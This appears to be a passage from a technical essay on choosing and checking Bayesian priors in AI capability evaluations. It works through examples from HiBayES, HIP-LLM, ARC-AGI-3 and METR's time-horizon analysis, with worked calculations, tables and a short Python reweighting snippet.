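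Their longer example is a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among the others, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A uniform prior on the difference gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But the share of girls among births is very stable, and known differences between populations are around half a point. A Normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 points reduces the estimate from 8 points to 0.2, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.5. The probability that the difference is positive falls to about 64%.

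Gelman and colleagues call the uniform prior "a strong statement" here because it treats a 20-point difference as being as plausible as a 0.1-point one. They add that it would work fine if the true differences were 5 points or more. An AI evaluator faces a similar problem when comparing a system before and after a minor update. If similar updates moved scores by half a point in the past, an 8-point gain with a standard error of 3.3 points is probably mostly luck.

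A bigger benchmark doesn't necessarily solve this. Smaller effects and more complex models require more data before the prior stops mattering, and evaluators with more data tend to want more detailed results, such as separate scores for 60 skills from a 3,000-question benchmark.

### Predicting a third domain from two

The prior on the between-group standard deviation τ is especially hard for data to override, because what the data reveal about τ depends mainly on the number of groups. Suppose an evaluator has measured every domain's logit perfectly, with unlimited attempts. A 95% confidence interval for τ would still be this wide:

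| Domains | Lower end, as a multiple of the observed standard deviation | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.2 |

The first use case in HiBayES has two domains. Luettgau and colleagues give τ a HalfNormal(0.1) prior, the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. This is a strong assumption, because it implies a probability of at least 95% that two domains will score within about 8 percentage points of each other. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a gap of 1.78 logits.

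An approximate posterior for τ follows from the published equations. With thousands of questions, sampling error is negligible. If the prior on the shared mean is flat, only the gap between the two domains carries information about τ, and that gap is normally distributed with variance 2τ². The log of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

−ln τ − 1.78²/(4τ²) − τ²/(2 × 0.1²)

The first two terms come from the data and the third from the prior. Setting the slope to zero gives the most probable τ. The table compares this value with those under a wider prior and with no prior term. These are new calculations, not results from the HiBayES paper. The last column gives a prediction for a third domain, with τ fixed at its most probable value to keep the arithmetic simple.

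| Prior on τ | Most probable τ | 95% range for a third domain's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HalfNormal(0.1) | 0.35 | 48% to 83% |
| HalfNormal(1) | 0.92 | 19% to 95% |
| None | 1.26 | 10% to 98% |

The data raise the estimate of τ to 0.35, although the HalfNormal(0.1) prior gave values that high a probability of only about 1 in 2,000. The prior still keeps the estimate from rising further. As a result, the model predicts with 96% probability that a third domain, such as cybersecurity, will score between coding and reasoning. This is far too confident, because if three domains are drawn at random from the same population, each is equally likely to be in the middle. Without other knowledge, the third therefore has a one in three chance of scoring between the first two. Averaging over the uncertainty in τ would change the first row very little and widen the other two ranges.

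The estimates for coding and reasoning are fine. Even with τ at 0.35, the pooling formula puts 97% of the weight on the coding data and 99% on the reasoning data, and the coding estimate moves by only about half a percentage point. Neither a comparison with the raw scores nor the sampler's diagnostics would reveal a problem. The error appears only in predictions about domains outside the test, which an evaluator needs to support a claim about general capability.

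The overall score is harder to interpret. By the same approximation, the interval for a typical domain should run from about 57% to 78%, but the published interval is wider. This is probably because the model has a redundancy like the one in the GAIA model's averages. The typical domain's logit is a sum, μ_overall + σ_overall × z_overall, and the data can't separate the two terms. If the published overall score is μ_overall, its interval is suitably wide, but mostly because of the extra term rather than because the data cover only two domains.

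The 0.1 scale recurs in the other two use cases. In the GAIA analysis, it applies to the spread between the three difficulty levels, although the benchmark's designers meant hard tasks to be much harder than easy ones. The model also has an effect for each of the 165 tasks, and these effects can account for most of the difference between levels, so the model can still fit the tested tasks well. But its prediction for a new hard task would probably be too optimistic.

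### When each group is small

With small groups, the same prior distorts the estimates as well. Suppose a system passes 9 of 10 tasks in a domain and the shared mean is 50%. With τ = 0.1, the pooling formula gives an estimate of 50.5%, so the nine passes count for almost nothing. With τ = 1, it gives 74%. (The exact binomial likelihood gives 51% and 77%.)

A full analysis estimates τ instead of fixing it, and the data could in principle raise it, as they did in the HiBayES example. But that happened only because each domain had thousands of questions, which left no other explanation for the gap. If the system had attempted only 19 tasks per domain and passed 9 in coding and 16 in reasoning, its scores would still have been 47% and 84%. The next table compares estimates from a model with a flat prior on the shared mean to separate estimates that use a uniform prior for each domain.

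| | HalfNormal(0.1) on τ | HalfNormal(1) on τ | No pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 65% | 53% | 48% |
| Reasoning | 67% | 78% | 81% |
| Probability that the reasoning rate exceeds 80% | 3% | 48% | 59% |

With a HalfNormal(0.1) prior on τ, a gap of 37 percentage points between domains shrinks to about 2. With only 19 tasks in each domain, chance can explain much of the gap, so τ stays near 0.1 and the model treats the domains as almost identical. Suppose an evaluator would act if there were at least a 10% probability that the success rate on reasoning tasks exceeded a capability threshold of 80%. The evaluator would act under HalfNormal(1) or without pooling, but not under HalfNormal(0.1).

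Luettgau and colleagues advise "mildly informative" priors so that data can overturn them. But an evaluator who copied the priors from their first example into a small evaluation, the kind HiBayES is meant for, would get the results in the first column.

### Choosing a prior for few groups

Removing the prior on τ doesn't help. With two groups, the likelihood falls only in proportion to 1/τ as τ grows, so the area under it is infinite and a flat prior gives an improper posterior. Gelman describes the result as an infinite estimate of τ, with no pooling. A flat prior on log τ also gives an improper posterior, whatever the number of groups, because it puts infinite weight near τ = 0, which the data can never rule out.

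Gelman's example is the eight schools data from coaching programmes for the SAT, a US college admission test scored from 200 to 800. He considers 100 points a realistic upper limit for τ, the standard deviation between schools. With all eight schools, a flat prior on τ works well, and most of the posterior lies below 20 points. With only the first three schools, the posterior has a very long tail of implausibly high values, and the schools are pooled too little. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points removes much of that tail without noticeably changing the rest.

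Gelman mainly criticizes the inverse-gamma prior on τ², which was popular because it suited Gibbs sampling. The BUGS examples set both its parameters to 0.001, which was meant to make it uninformative. On the eight schools data, this prior peaks sharply near zero and pulls the posterior toward zero. With both parameters set to 1, the prior is concentrated between 0.5 and 5 points, where the likelihood is nearly flat, so the posterior for τ nearly matches the prior. HalfNormal(0.1) has much the same effect in the 19-task example.

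Gelman recommended a flat prior on τ for five or more groups, and the half-t family, which includes the half-Cauchy, for fewer. His preferences later changed, and a 2018 post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, favours a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. If the typical domain is at 50%, τ = 1 on the logit scale puts about two thirds of domains between 27% and 73%. This prior is a sensible starting point for many benchmarks, but it may be too narrow for individual agent tasks.

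Some evidence favours inverse-gamma priors. In simulations, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found that they generally gave shorter intervals than half-t priors with similar coverage, which is an advantage if the interval is the main interest. Half-t priors gave less bias in τ in most settings.

The shape of a prior's tail can matter as much as its scale. Gelman points out that the half-Cauchy slopes gently far from zero, so strong data can outweigh it, while the half-normal drops off steeply. In the two-domain HiBayES example, replacing HalfNormal(0.1) with a half-Cauchy of the same scale raises the most probable τ from 0.35 to 0.73. An analyst who believes, but isn't sure, that domains differ little can express this with a heavy-tailed prior.

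### Priors from earlier AI systems

Evaluators often have results from earlier AI systems that seem worth using. Luettgau and colleagues suggest using experience with systems from the same family or developer to decide which success rates are plausible. As a future extension, they propose evaluation systems that store posteriors and reuse them as priors for later evaluations, inside a company or openly. They expect this to reduce uncertainty as experience grows.

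Using an old posterior as the prior can work well if the AI system stays the same and only the benchmark changes. It can mislead when the system is new, because the posterior for the old system's success rate doesn't allow for improvement. Suppose earlier systems failed 98 attempts in a row. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%. A new system then passes 14 of 20 tasks (70%). Using the old posterior as the prior gives Beta(15, 105), with a mean of 12.5% and a 95% credible interval of about 7% to 19%.

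The system has just passed 70% of its tasks, but the model gives less than a 1 in 1,000 probability that its success rate exceeds 25%. If the system kept passing 70% of tasks, the posterior mean would take 245 tasks to reach 50%. More data on the old systems would make this worse by narrowing the prior further.

Large jumps between AI systems do happen. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When it launched in March 2026, the best of four leading systems scored 0.50% and the worst 0.10%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By July the best verified score was 7.78% (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

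An evaluator using a hierarchical model in March might have treated the four systems and the next one as draws from the same distribution. On the logit scale, the four scores have a mean of −6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.73. GPT-6 Astra's score is almost nine standard deviations above that mean. The standard deviation reflects how much the leading systems differed in one month, so it was no guide to how much the next generation would improve. Adding a trend over time would help, though a trend fitted to a few months of scores near 0% could easily have missed the jump too.

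For each level a system completes, the benchmark divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the system took, then squares the result, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25%. Because these scores aren't pass rates, the beta calculation doesn't apply to them directly.

Changes in how people run the test may also explain part of the rise. The launch scores came from runs without a harness, the software that manages a system's memory and tools, whereas ARC Prize's standard harness in September let systems carry notes forward. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retaining a system's earlier reasoning and compacting long histories. With a harness adapted in this way, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra,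 also with an adapted set-up. A prior based on the March results would have been badly wrong whether the later gains came from the systems or the harness.

### Letting new data overrule old data

There are several ways to use old results without trusting them completely. One is to discount them. If each of the 98 old failures counts as a tenth of a failure, the prior becomes Beta(1, 10.8). Another is a mixture prior, which might give a 90% probability to "the new system is like the old ones", represented by Beta(1, 99), and a 10% probability to "something has changed", represented by a uniform distribution. Here are the posterior means if the new system passes none or 14 of its 20 tasks:

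| Prior | After 0 of 20 | After 14 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Old results at full strength | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Old results at one tenth strength | 3.1% | 47% |
| Mixture, 90% old and 10% uniform | 0.9% | 68% |
| Uniform | 4.5% | 68% |

The mixture does well in both cases. If the new system performs like the old ones, the estimate is nearly as low as with the full-strength prior. If it passes 14 tasks, that result is so improbable under the old component that the component's weight falls practically to zero. This would happen even if the uniform component had an initial probability of one in a million. Discounting works less well because it weakens the old results by the same amount whether or not the new results agree with them.

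Borderline results are harder to interpret because the posterior depends heavily on the uniform component's initial probability of 10%. After 3 passes in 20, the mixture gives about a 60% probability to the uniform component and 40% to the old one. With an initial probability of 1%, the uniform component's posterior probability would be only about 12%. The analyst can't estimate the initial probability from the old results, because it concerns how often new systems differ sharply from them. A record of past jumps between generations would be a better guide.

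Heavy-tailed priors have a similar effect on the logit scale. Suppose an analyst centres a prior with a scale of 1 on the logit of a 1% success rate. After 14 passes in 20, the posterior peaks at 48% under a normal prior and at 67% under a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom. The estimates differ because a normal prior pulls harder the further the data are from its centre, whereas a Student-t prior's pull eventually weakens.

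### Stated priors can be criticised

Luettgau and colleagues respond to the common objection that Bayesian priors are subjective. They accept that the analyst has choices to make, but argue that Bayesian analysts state those choices explicitly, so other researchers can scrutinise them. Their own paper prints the whole model, for example, so anyone can work out what HalfNormal(0.1) implies for a third domain.

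Methods without a stated prior also rely on assumptions, and some include something that acts as a prior, such as the penalty term in METR's time-horizon analysis.

Stating priors only helps if authors publish all of them, including the defaults that don't appear in brms and Bambi formulas, and readers check what they imply. Many readers won't notice that a standard deviation of 0.1 logits is small. Reporting the implied range of scores next to each prior would make the priors much easier to criticize.

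Gelman regards weak priors as provisional. He argues that if the posterior makes no sense, the analyst must know something the prior left out and should revise the prior. That is good advice for research, but in a threshold decision it gives a developer who dislikes the result a respectable reason to keep adjusting the prior. An evaluator who has agreed on the prior in advance can limit this by publishing the original result alongside any revised one.

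## Checking how far a result depends on the prior

In the 0-of-20 example, a uniform prior and Beta(1, 9) led to opposite decisions at a cut-off of 0.10, and no sampler diagnostic would have given a warning. Analysts can check how much a result depends on the prior in several other ways. Most appear in *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a long guide to building and checking models, and in its book-length successor. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Workflow book*, describe the successor as a flexible framework and "not a checklist or cookbook". Each check misses something, so a small evaluation usually needs more than one.

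### Simulating scores from the prior

A prior predictive check turns priors into imaginary evaluation results, which are much easier to judge than standard deviations in logits. The procedure is:

1. Draw a value for every unknown from its prior.
2. Use those values to simulate a complete table of passes and failures.
3. Calculate a few summaries of the table, such as the overall score and the gap between domains.
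4. Repeat about a thousand times and look for results that nobody would believe.

PyMC's `pm.sample_prior_predictive()` does the simulation. The check needs no real results, so an evaluator can run it while still designing the test.

Here is how often two domains would differ by a given amount under three priors on the between-group standard deviation τ. A gap of 1 logit could mean success rates of 50% and 73%, and a gap of 5 logits could mean 8% and 92%.

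| Prior on τ | Gap over 1 logit | Gap over 5 logits |
|---|---|---|
| HalfNormal(0.1) | 1 in 4,200 | Almost never |
| HalfNormal(1) | 31% | 1% |
| HalfNormal(10) | 83% | 51% |

The last prior is implausible because it implies that an AI system will be nearly perfect in one domain and nearly useless in another about half the time. The first, HalfNormal(0.1), is too narrow for most benchmarks. In the HiBayES example, coding and reasoning differed by 1.78 logits, and a gap that large has a probability of less than one in a million under this prior. Simulating a thousand score tables from it would have shown the two domains nearly equal every time.

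*Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) describes prior predictive checks as "checking consistency with domain expertise". The checks are therefore less useful when that expertise is out of date. In March 2026, when the best system scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, an evaluator might well have rejected a prior because it generated scores above 60%.

A prior can also pass this check and still determine the conclusion. A system has a 5% chance of failing 20 tasks in a row under the uniform prior and a 31% chance under Beta(1, 9). Neither prior generates implausible score tables, so the check gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

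In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) used real data to predict body fat from 13 measurements. They gave every coefficient a Normal(0, 1) prior, which looked reasonable in preliminary simulations. But wrist circumference varies far less between people than abdomen circumference, so its coefficient has to be larger. The prior pulled the wrist coefficient towards zero, to −1.45, compared with −1.86 under a prior adjusted for each measurement's spread. An evaluation model that includes both task length in minutes and a yes-or-no variable for tool access could easily have the same problem.

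### Refitting under other priors

The most direct check is to choose several defensible priors, refit the model under each and report all the verdicts. For the system that failed 20 tasks, with a threshold of 10%, the results are:

| Prior | Exceedance probability | Decision at a cut-off of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal(0, 1.5) on the logit | 0.19 | Act |
| Uniform on the success rate | 0.109 | Act |
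| Beta(1, 9) on the success rate | 0.047 | Don't act |
| Normal(0, 10) on the logit | 0.005 | Don't act |

A prior predictive check would rule out Normal(0, 10), because most of its simulated scores are near 0% or 100%. The other three priors give values from 0.047 to 0.19, so a report should state that the decision depends on the prior.

Refitting is quick on a small evaluation, so the main difficulty is choosing the alternative priors. Three priors based on the same old results may be similar and all be wrong. In a hierarchical model with few domains, at least one alternative should change the prior on τ substantially, since the data provide little information about τ. In the earlier example with 19 tasks per domain, replacing HalfNormal(0.1) with HalfNormal(1) raised the probability that the reasoning rate exceeded 80% from 3% to 48%.

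### Power-scaling

Power-scaling creates the alternative priors automatically. It raises the prior density to a power α. Values below 1 flatten the prior and values above 1 sharpen it. A normal prior keeps its centre while its standard deviation is divided by √α, and Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1). For the 0-of-20 example with a Beta(1, 9) prior:

| Power α | Scaled prior | Posterior | Probability of exceeding 10% |
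|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Beta(1, 5) | Beta(1, 25) | 0.072 |
| 1 | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(1, 29) | 0.047 |
| 2 | Beta(1, 17) | Beta(1, 37) | 0.020 |

At a cut-off of 0.10 the decision is the same in every row. At 0.05, halving the strength of the prior would change it.

The analyst doesn't have to refit anything. The scaled posterior differs from the original only by a factor of prior^(α−1), so it is enough to give each existing draw that weight:

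```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import beta

theta = draws["posterior"]["theta"].values.ravel()
for power in (0.5, 1, 2):
    weight = beta.pdf(theta, 1, 9) ** (power - 1)
    print(power, np.sum(weight * (theta > 0.10)) / np.sum(weight))
```

Kallioinen and colleagues' R package, priorsense, does this for models fitted in Stan. It checks the reweighting with the k̂ diagnostic, as in leave-one-out cross-validation. It also gives each unknown a sensitivity score based on how far the posterior moves as α changes. Kallioinen and colleagues treat scores of 0.05 or more as a warning. For a normal posterior, a score of 0.05 means the mean shifts by roughly 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.

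The package then scales the likelihood in the same way, which imitates having more or less data. If the posterior responds to scaling the prior but hardly to scaling the likelihood, the data are probably weak. If it responds to both, the prior and the data may conflict, but this pattern can also appear when they don't. For Beta(1, 9) and 20 failures, the scores are about 0.11 for the prior and 0.28 for the likelihood, even though both point to a low success rate. A plot of the posterior mean against α shows whether there is a real conflict, because in that case the two kinds of scaling move the mean in opposite directions.

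In a hierarchical model, the analyst should scale only the top-level priors, which in the three-level PyMC model are those on `mu`, `sd_domain` and `sd_task`. Squaring the prior on the standardised effects as well would shrink them by 29%, which amounts to changing the standard deviations a second time. Scaling the likelihood imitates more attempts or questions within each group but doesn't add groups, so it can't show whether testing more domains would help.

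### What power-scaling misses

Power-scaling has no effect on a uniform prior, because its density is constant and a constant raised to a power is still constant. Every draw gets the same weight, so in the 0-of-20 example the exceedance probability stays at 0.109 for every α and the sensitivity score is zero, even though a Beta(1, 9) prior would reverse the decision at a cut-off of 0.10. Flat priors on regression coefficients cause the same problem, so Kallioinen and colleagues had to replace the flat defaults in brms before they could use the method.

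The result of power-scaling also depends on the scale on which the analyst wrote the prior. A uniform prior on the success rate is identical to a standard logistic prior on its logit, and both give an exceedance probability of 0.109. Power-scaling leaves the uniform prior unchanged because its density is constant, but it changes the logistic prior, and the probability becomes 0.039 at α = 0.5 and 0.315 at α = 2. Two analysts with the same model and the same posterior could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the posterior is sensitive to the prior.

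Power-scaling also tests only priors that resemble the original. In the example with 19 tasks per domain, it changes HalfNormal(0.1) to HalfNormal(0.14) or HalfNormal(0.07). By an approximate calculation, the probability that the reasoning rate exceeds 80% stays between about 3% and 5%, far below the 48% under HalfNormal(1). The result looks stable because all the scaled priors assume that domains barely differ. The score for τ would still show sensitivity to the prior, since the posterior for τ follows its prior closely.

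Kallioinen and colleagues found the same thing in a trial with 220 yes-or-no results from 50 children with ear infections. They compared five priors on how much the children differed, one of which they considered unreasonable because it assumed very small differences. For that prior, power-scaling showed sensitivity in the parameter the prior applied to, but not in the average or the treatment effects. Yet refitting under the other priors changed those estimates too. An evaluator should therefore check the sensitivity scores for the standard deviations as well as for the final verdict, and refit under a clearly different prior if any of them is high.

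Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. A deliberately chosen prior can be influential for good reasons.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration tests the computation by fitting the model to evaluations simulated from the prior. In the version from *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018), the analyst counts how many posterior draws fall below the true value used in each simulation. If 640 of 999 draws do, the rank is 640. Over many repetitions, the ranks should be spread evenly from 0 to 999.

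The even spread follows from an identity. If θ′ is drawn from the prior and the data y from the likelihood given θ′, then averaging the resulting posteriors gives back the prior:

∫∫ p(θ | y) p(y | θ′) p(θ′) dy dθ′ = p(θ)

A histogram of the ranks shows the kind of error. A U shape means the computed posteriors are too narrow on average, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased in one direction. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 repetitions per bar, so 300 repetitions would support 15 bars. Correlated draws produce spikes at both ends, so the analyst has to thin the draws before computing the ranks, for example by keeping only every tenth one.

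The identity holds for any proper prior, even a poor one, so this check can't show that a prior is right. Beta(20, 100) would pass, even though its credible intervals from 30 questions never contained the truth when the true success rate was 50%, because the simulation would almost never generate a system with that rate. HalfNormal(0.1) would pass for the same reason, since the simulated domains would all be nearly equal. Talts and colleagues limit the method to "the computational aspect of our analysis".

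*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) adds "checking" to the name because the procedure measures miscalibration but doesn't correct it. The paper also shows how to catch an error that the parameter ranks miss. If the software ignores the data, the "posterior" draws and the true value both come from the prior, so the ranks are still uniform. A PyMC user who forgot to write `observed=` could therefore get a flat histogram. Ranking the log-likelihood of the data as well as the parameters exposes the mistake.

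Averaging over the prior can also hide a problem that affects only some datasets. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, therefore start from the real data. They draw parameter values from the fitted posterior, simulate new data, refit the model to the real and simulated data together, and rank the original values among the new draws. They tested this on a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five measurements, which is like an evaluation with 50 tasks and five scored attempts at each. The original method found no problem with either the centred or the non-centred form in 500 repetitions. Posterior SBC found problems with the non-centred form when the groups differed a lot and the measurements were precise. When the groups differed little and the measurements were noisy, the centred form often overestimated τ, which would cause too little pooling.

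Stan also gave warnings in those cases, but they didn't show which way the estimates were wrong. The new version still uses the analyst's prior throughout, so it provides no more evidence than the original that the prior is sensible.

### Using a set of priors

An analyst can use a set of priors from the start and report the highest and lowest results, instead of choosing one prior and testing others afterwards. Statisticians call this imprecise probability. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI evaluation in a framework called HIP-LLM.

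They introduce the idea with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. If the prior is Beta(a, b) with a and b each anywhere from 1 to 3, the posterior mean is (3 + a)/(10 + a + b). It is lowest at a = 1 and b = 3, where it is 0.29, and highest at a = 3 and b = 1, where it is 0.43. (The paper gives 0.31 to 0.38, which is too narrow.)

For the 0-of-20 example, Beta(1, b) priors with b from 1 to 9 give exceedance probabilities from 0.047 to 0.109. The result is undecided because this range includes the 0.10 cut-off, so some of the priors would justify acting and others would not. If both bounds were above the cut-off, every prior in the set would justify acting, and if both were below it, none would.

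The bounds depend heavily on which priors the analyst includes, and one implausible prior at the corner of the set can determine the result. If a can be anywhere from 1 to 2, the upper bound rises to 0.34, and the system would need to fail 36 times in a row to be cleared under every prior in the set. That bound comes from Beta(2, 1), which has a mean success rate of 67%, and few people would defend that prior for this task.

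HIP-LLM's example of choosing a set of priors has this problem. An assessor believes that a system's reliability is between 80% and 90%, and the paper translates this belief into a from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. But a = 8 with b = 4 gives a mean of 67%. To represent the stated belief, the analyst would have to restrict a and b jointly.

The full framework divides each domain into subdomains, whose success rates come from a beta distribution. The mean and concentration of that distribution have their own priors, and the settings of those priors vary within intervals. The software tries 160 combinations of these settings per domain, computes the posterior for each and keeps the outermost curves. It also weights tasks by how often they would come up in actual use.

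Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared HIP-LLM with HiBayES on simulated data. With 100 to 1,000 samples in each of four subdomains, HIP-LLM's 90% intervals were 13% to 19% wider than HiBayES's. With ten times as much data, the widths were practically equal. The results of that larger test contain an error, however, because two of the ranges reported for HIP-LLM's median lie outside their own 90% intervals. Even the smaller test had 1,900 samples in total. With 20 tasks, intervals can widen far more, as the rise in width from 0.109 to 0.34 shows.

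The paper describes HiBayES as using non-informative priors. This is wrong, because the HalfNormal(0.1) prior is informative, and it is a good reason to try more than one prior.

### Asking experts and language models

One way to choose priors is prior elicitation, which turns a person's knowledge into a distribution. It works best with questions about scores, since few people can answer questions about logits. Suppose an expert thinks the success rate is as likely to be above 7.4% as below it. In the Beta(1, b) family, the prior with that median is Beta(1, 9). The analyst should then tell the expert that this prior implies a 39% chance of exceeding the 10% threshold, because the expert may disagree and want to revise the answer.

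*Prior specification for regression models* (Bürkner and Vehtari, 2025) calls choosing priors "a highly challenging and complex topic". Experts who help choose them can be overconfident and expensive, and several researchers have tried asking language models instead.

In one experiment in *LLM-BI* (2025), a language model turned written beliefs into priors, and the posterior was nearly identical to one from hand-written priors. However, the 100 data points were enough to overwhelm the differences between the priors, so the result is little evidence about small datasets. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler and Hellton, 2025) found that language models could suggest the correct direction for different associations, but that their moderately informative priors were often too confident and agreed poorly with the data.

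*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven language models 400 questions about health, personality and employment statistics. The language models were overconfident, and their 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger language models gave more accurate estimates, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. On a US health survey, the language models' median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. A similar tendency to underestimate would be dangerous in a prior for a harmful capability.

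Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to calculate how much to widen them. An AI evaluator could calibrate on earlier systems in the same way, but the correction assumes that the new system resembles the earlier ones, which may not be true.

The most careful test so far is Zou and Liu's *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), which used language models to centre the priors in regressions and compared the predictions with those from the best conventional prior centred on zero. On 18 outside problems with 20 data points each, the language model's prior reduced prediction error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six, made little difference on eight, and increased error by 8.8% to 57% on four. All of these outside tests used one inexpensive language model, so a stronger one might do better.

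The average of 20 answers from a language model was no more accurate than a single answer, and the errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and two vendors' models. Combining 20 answers as if they were independent would give a prior with less than a quarter of the appropriate standard deviation. It was safer to mix the language model's prior with a weak one and let the data determine the weights, much like the mixture prior for old evaluation results. In the outside tests, the mixture was never more than 7.5% worse than the better alternative.

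None of these experiments involved AI capability evaluations. Zou and Liu found that the benefit came from the variable names, and that without them the language models defaulted to priors centred at or near zero. Language models will not have been trained on results for a newly trained AI system, so the priors they suggest would probably reflect its predecessors. They may still be useful for proposing alternative priors to try in a refit, where a bad suggestion does less harm.

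### What to report

A reader needs enough information to repeat the analysis with a different prior. For the 0-of-20 example, the following would be sufficient:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Success rate on further tasks of the same kind; threshold 10%, cut-off 0.10, both fixed before testing |
| Data and model | 0 passes in 20 tasks, one attempt each; binomial with a single success rate |
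| Prior on the probability scale | Beta(1, 9): mean 10%, 95% range 0.3% to 34%, 39% probability of exceeding the threshold |
| Diagnostics | None needed, as the posterior has an exact formula; for a sampled model, R-hat, effective sample size, divergences and posterior predictive checks |
| Verdict | Exceedance probability 0.047, no action |
| Verdict under other priors | Uniform: 0.109, act. Normal(0, 1.5) on the logit: 0.19, act |

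With a last row like this one, the evaluator should run more tasks before clearing the system.

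## One dataset, several models: METR's time horizons

METR publishes its analysis code and the results behind its time horizons, and several analysts have fitted their own statistical models to those results. They roughly agree on how fast AI systems have improved, but not on how capable any one system is. METR estimated that one system from late 2025 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks 42 minutes long, while a Bayesian reanalysis of the same data put that length at about 5 minutes.

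### Tasks, timings and a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each AI system succeeds 50% of the time. For OpenAI's o3, this 50% time horizon was about 110 minutes. The horizon of the leading systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

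The suite that METR used in early 2026 has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to 30 hours. They fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable timings for 29% of tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Each AI system typically makes eight attempts at each task.

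A METR research note by Alexander Barry (2026) sets out the statistical model. For a task of length t,

logit(p) = β × (log h − log t)

When t equals h, the success probability is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success the odds are 4, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of 0.6. Its fitted curve looks like this:

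| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, so there are very few results from the lower half of the curve.

METR fits h and β separately for each AI system. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single-task families. It computes confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples families, then tasks within them, then attempts. METR (2026) notes that the intervals have historically extended about a factor of 2 in each direction and are wider for recent systems such as Claude Opus 4.5.

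According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always passed about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed another third. So a 50% success rate on tasks of a certain length doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of passing each one.

### A penalty that worked as a prior

Until 3 March 2026, METR's analysis included an unintended penalty on steep slopes. In Barry's notation, the software maximized

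C × log-likelihood − β²

with C = 10. Dividing by C doesn't change where the maximum is, so this is the same as maximizing

log-likelihood − β²/C

A Normal(0, s) prior on β would add −β²/(2s²) to the log-likelihood. The two expressions match when s = √(C/2). METR's estimates were therefore the peak of a posterior with a flat prior on log h and a normal prior on the slope, centred on zero. Nobody had chosen this prior on the slope, under which the most plausible value is zero, where task length makes no difference, and half the probability goes to systems that do better on longer tasks.

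With C = 10, s would be about 2.2, which is too wide to matter for slopes near 0.6. But Barry gives the likelihood only up to a constant factor, and scaling the likelihood down makes the equivalent prior narrower. A rough calculation that assumes task lengths are spread evenly on a log scale suggests that s must have been about 0.4 or 0.5 to have an effect as large as METR found.

That effect was largest for the strongest systems, and correcting the mistake lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For example, if the data for Opus 4.6 fix its success rate on 2.5-hour tasks at 72% and the penalty flattens the slope from 0.60 to 0.55, the curve pivots around the 2.5-hour point. It then falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the 50% horizon rises from 12 hours to almost 14, while the 80% horizon drops from 71 minutes to 67. A weak system's curve pivots at a task length where the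 system usually fails, so the penalty tended to lower its 50% horizon.

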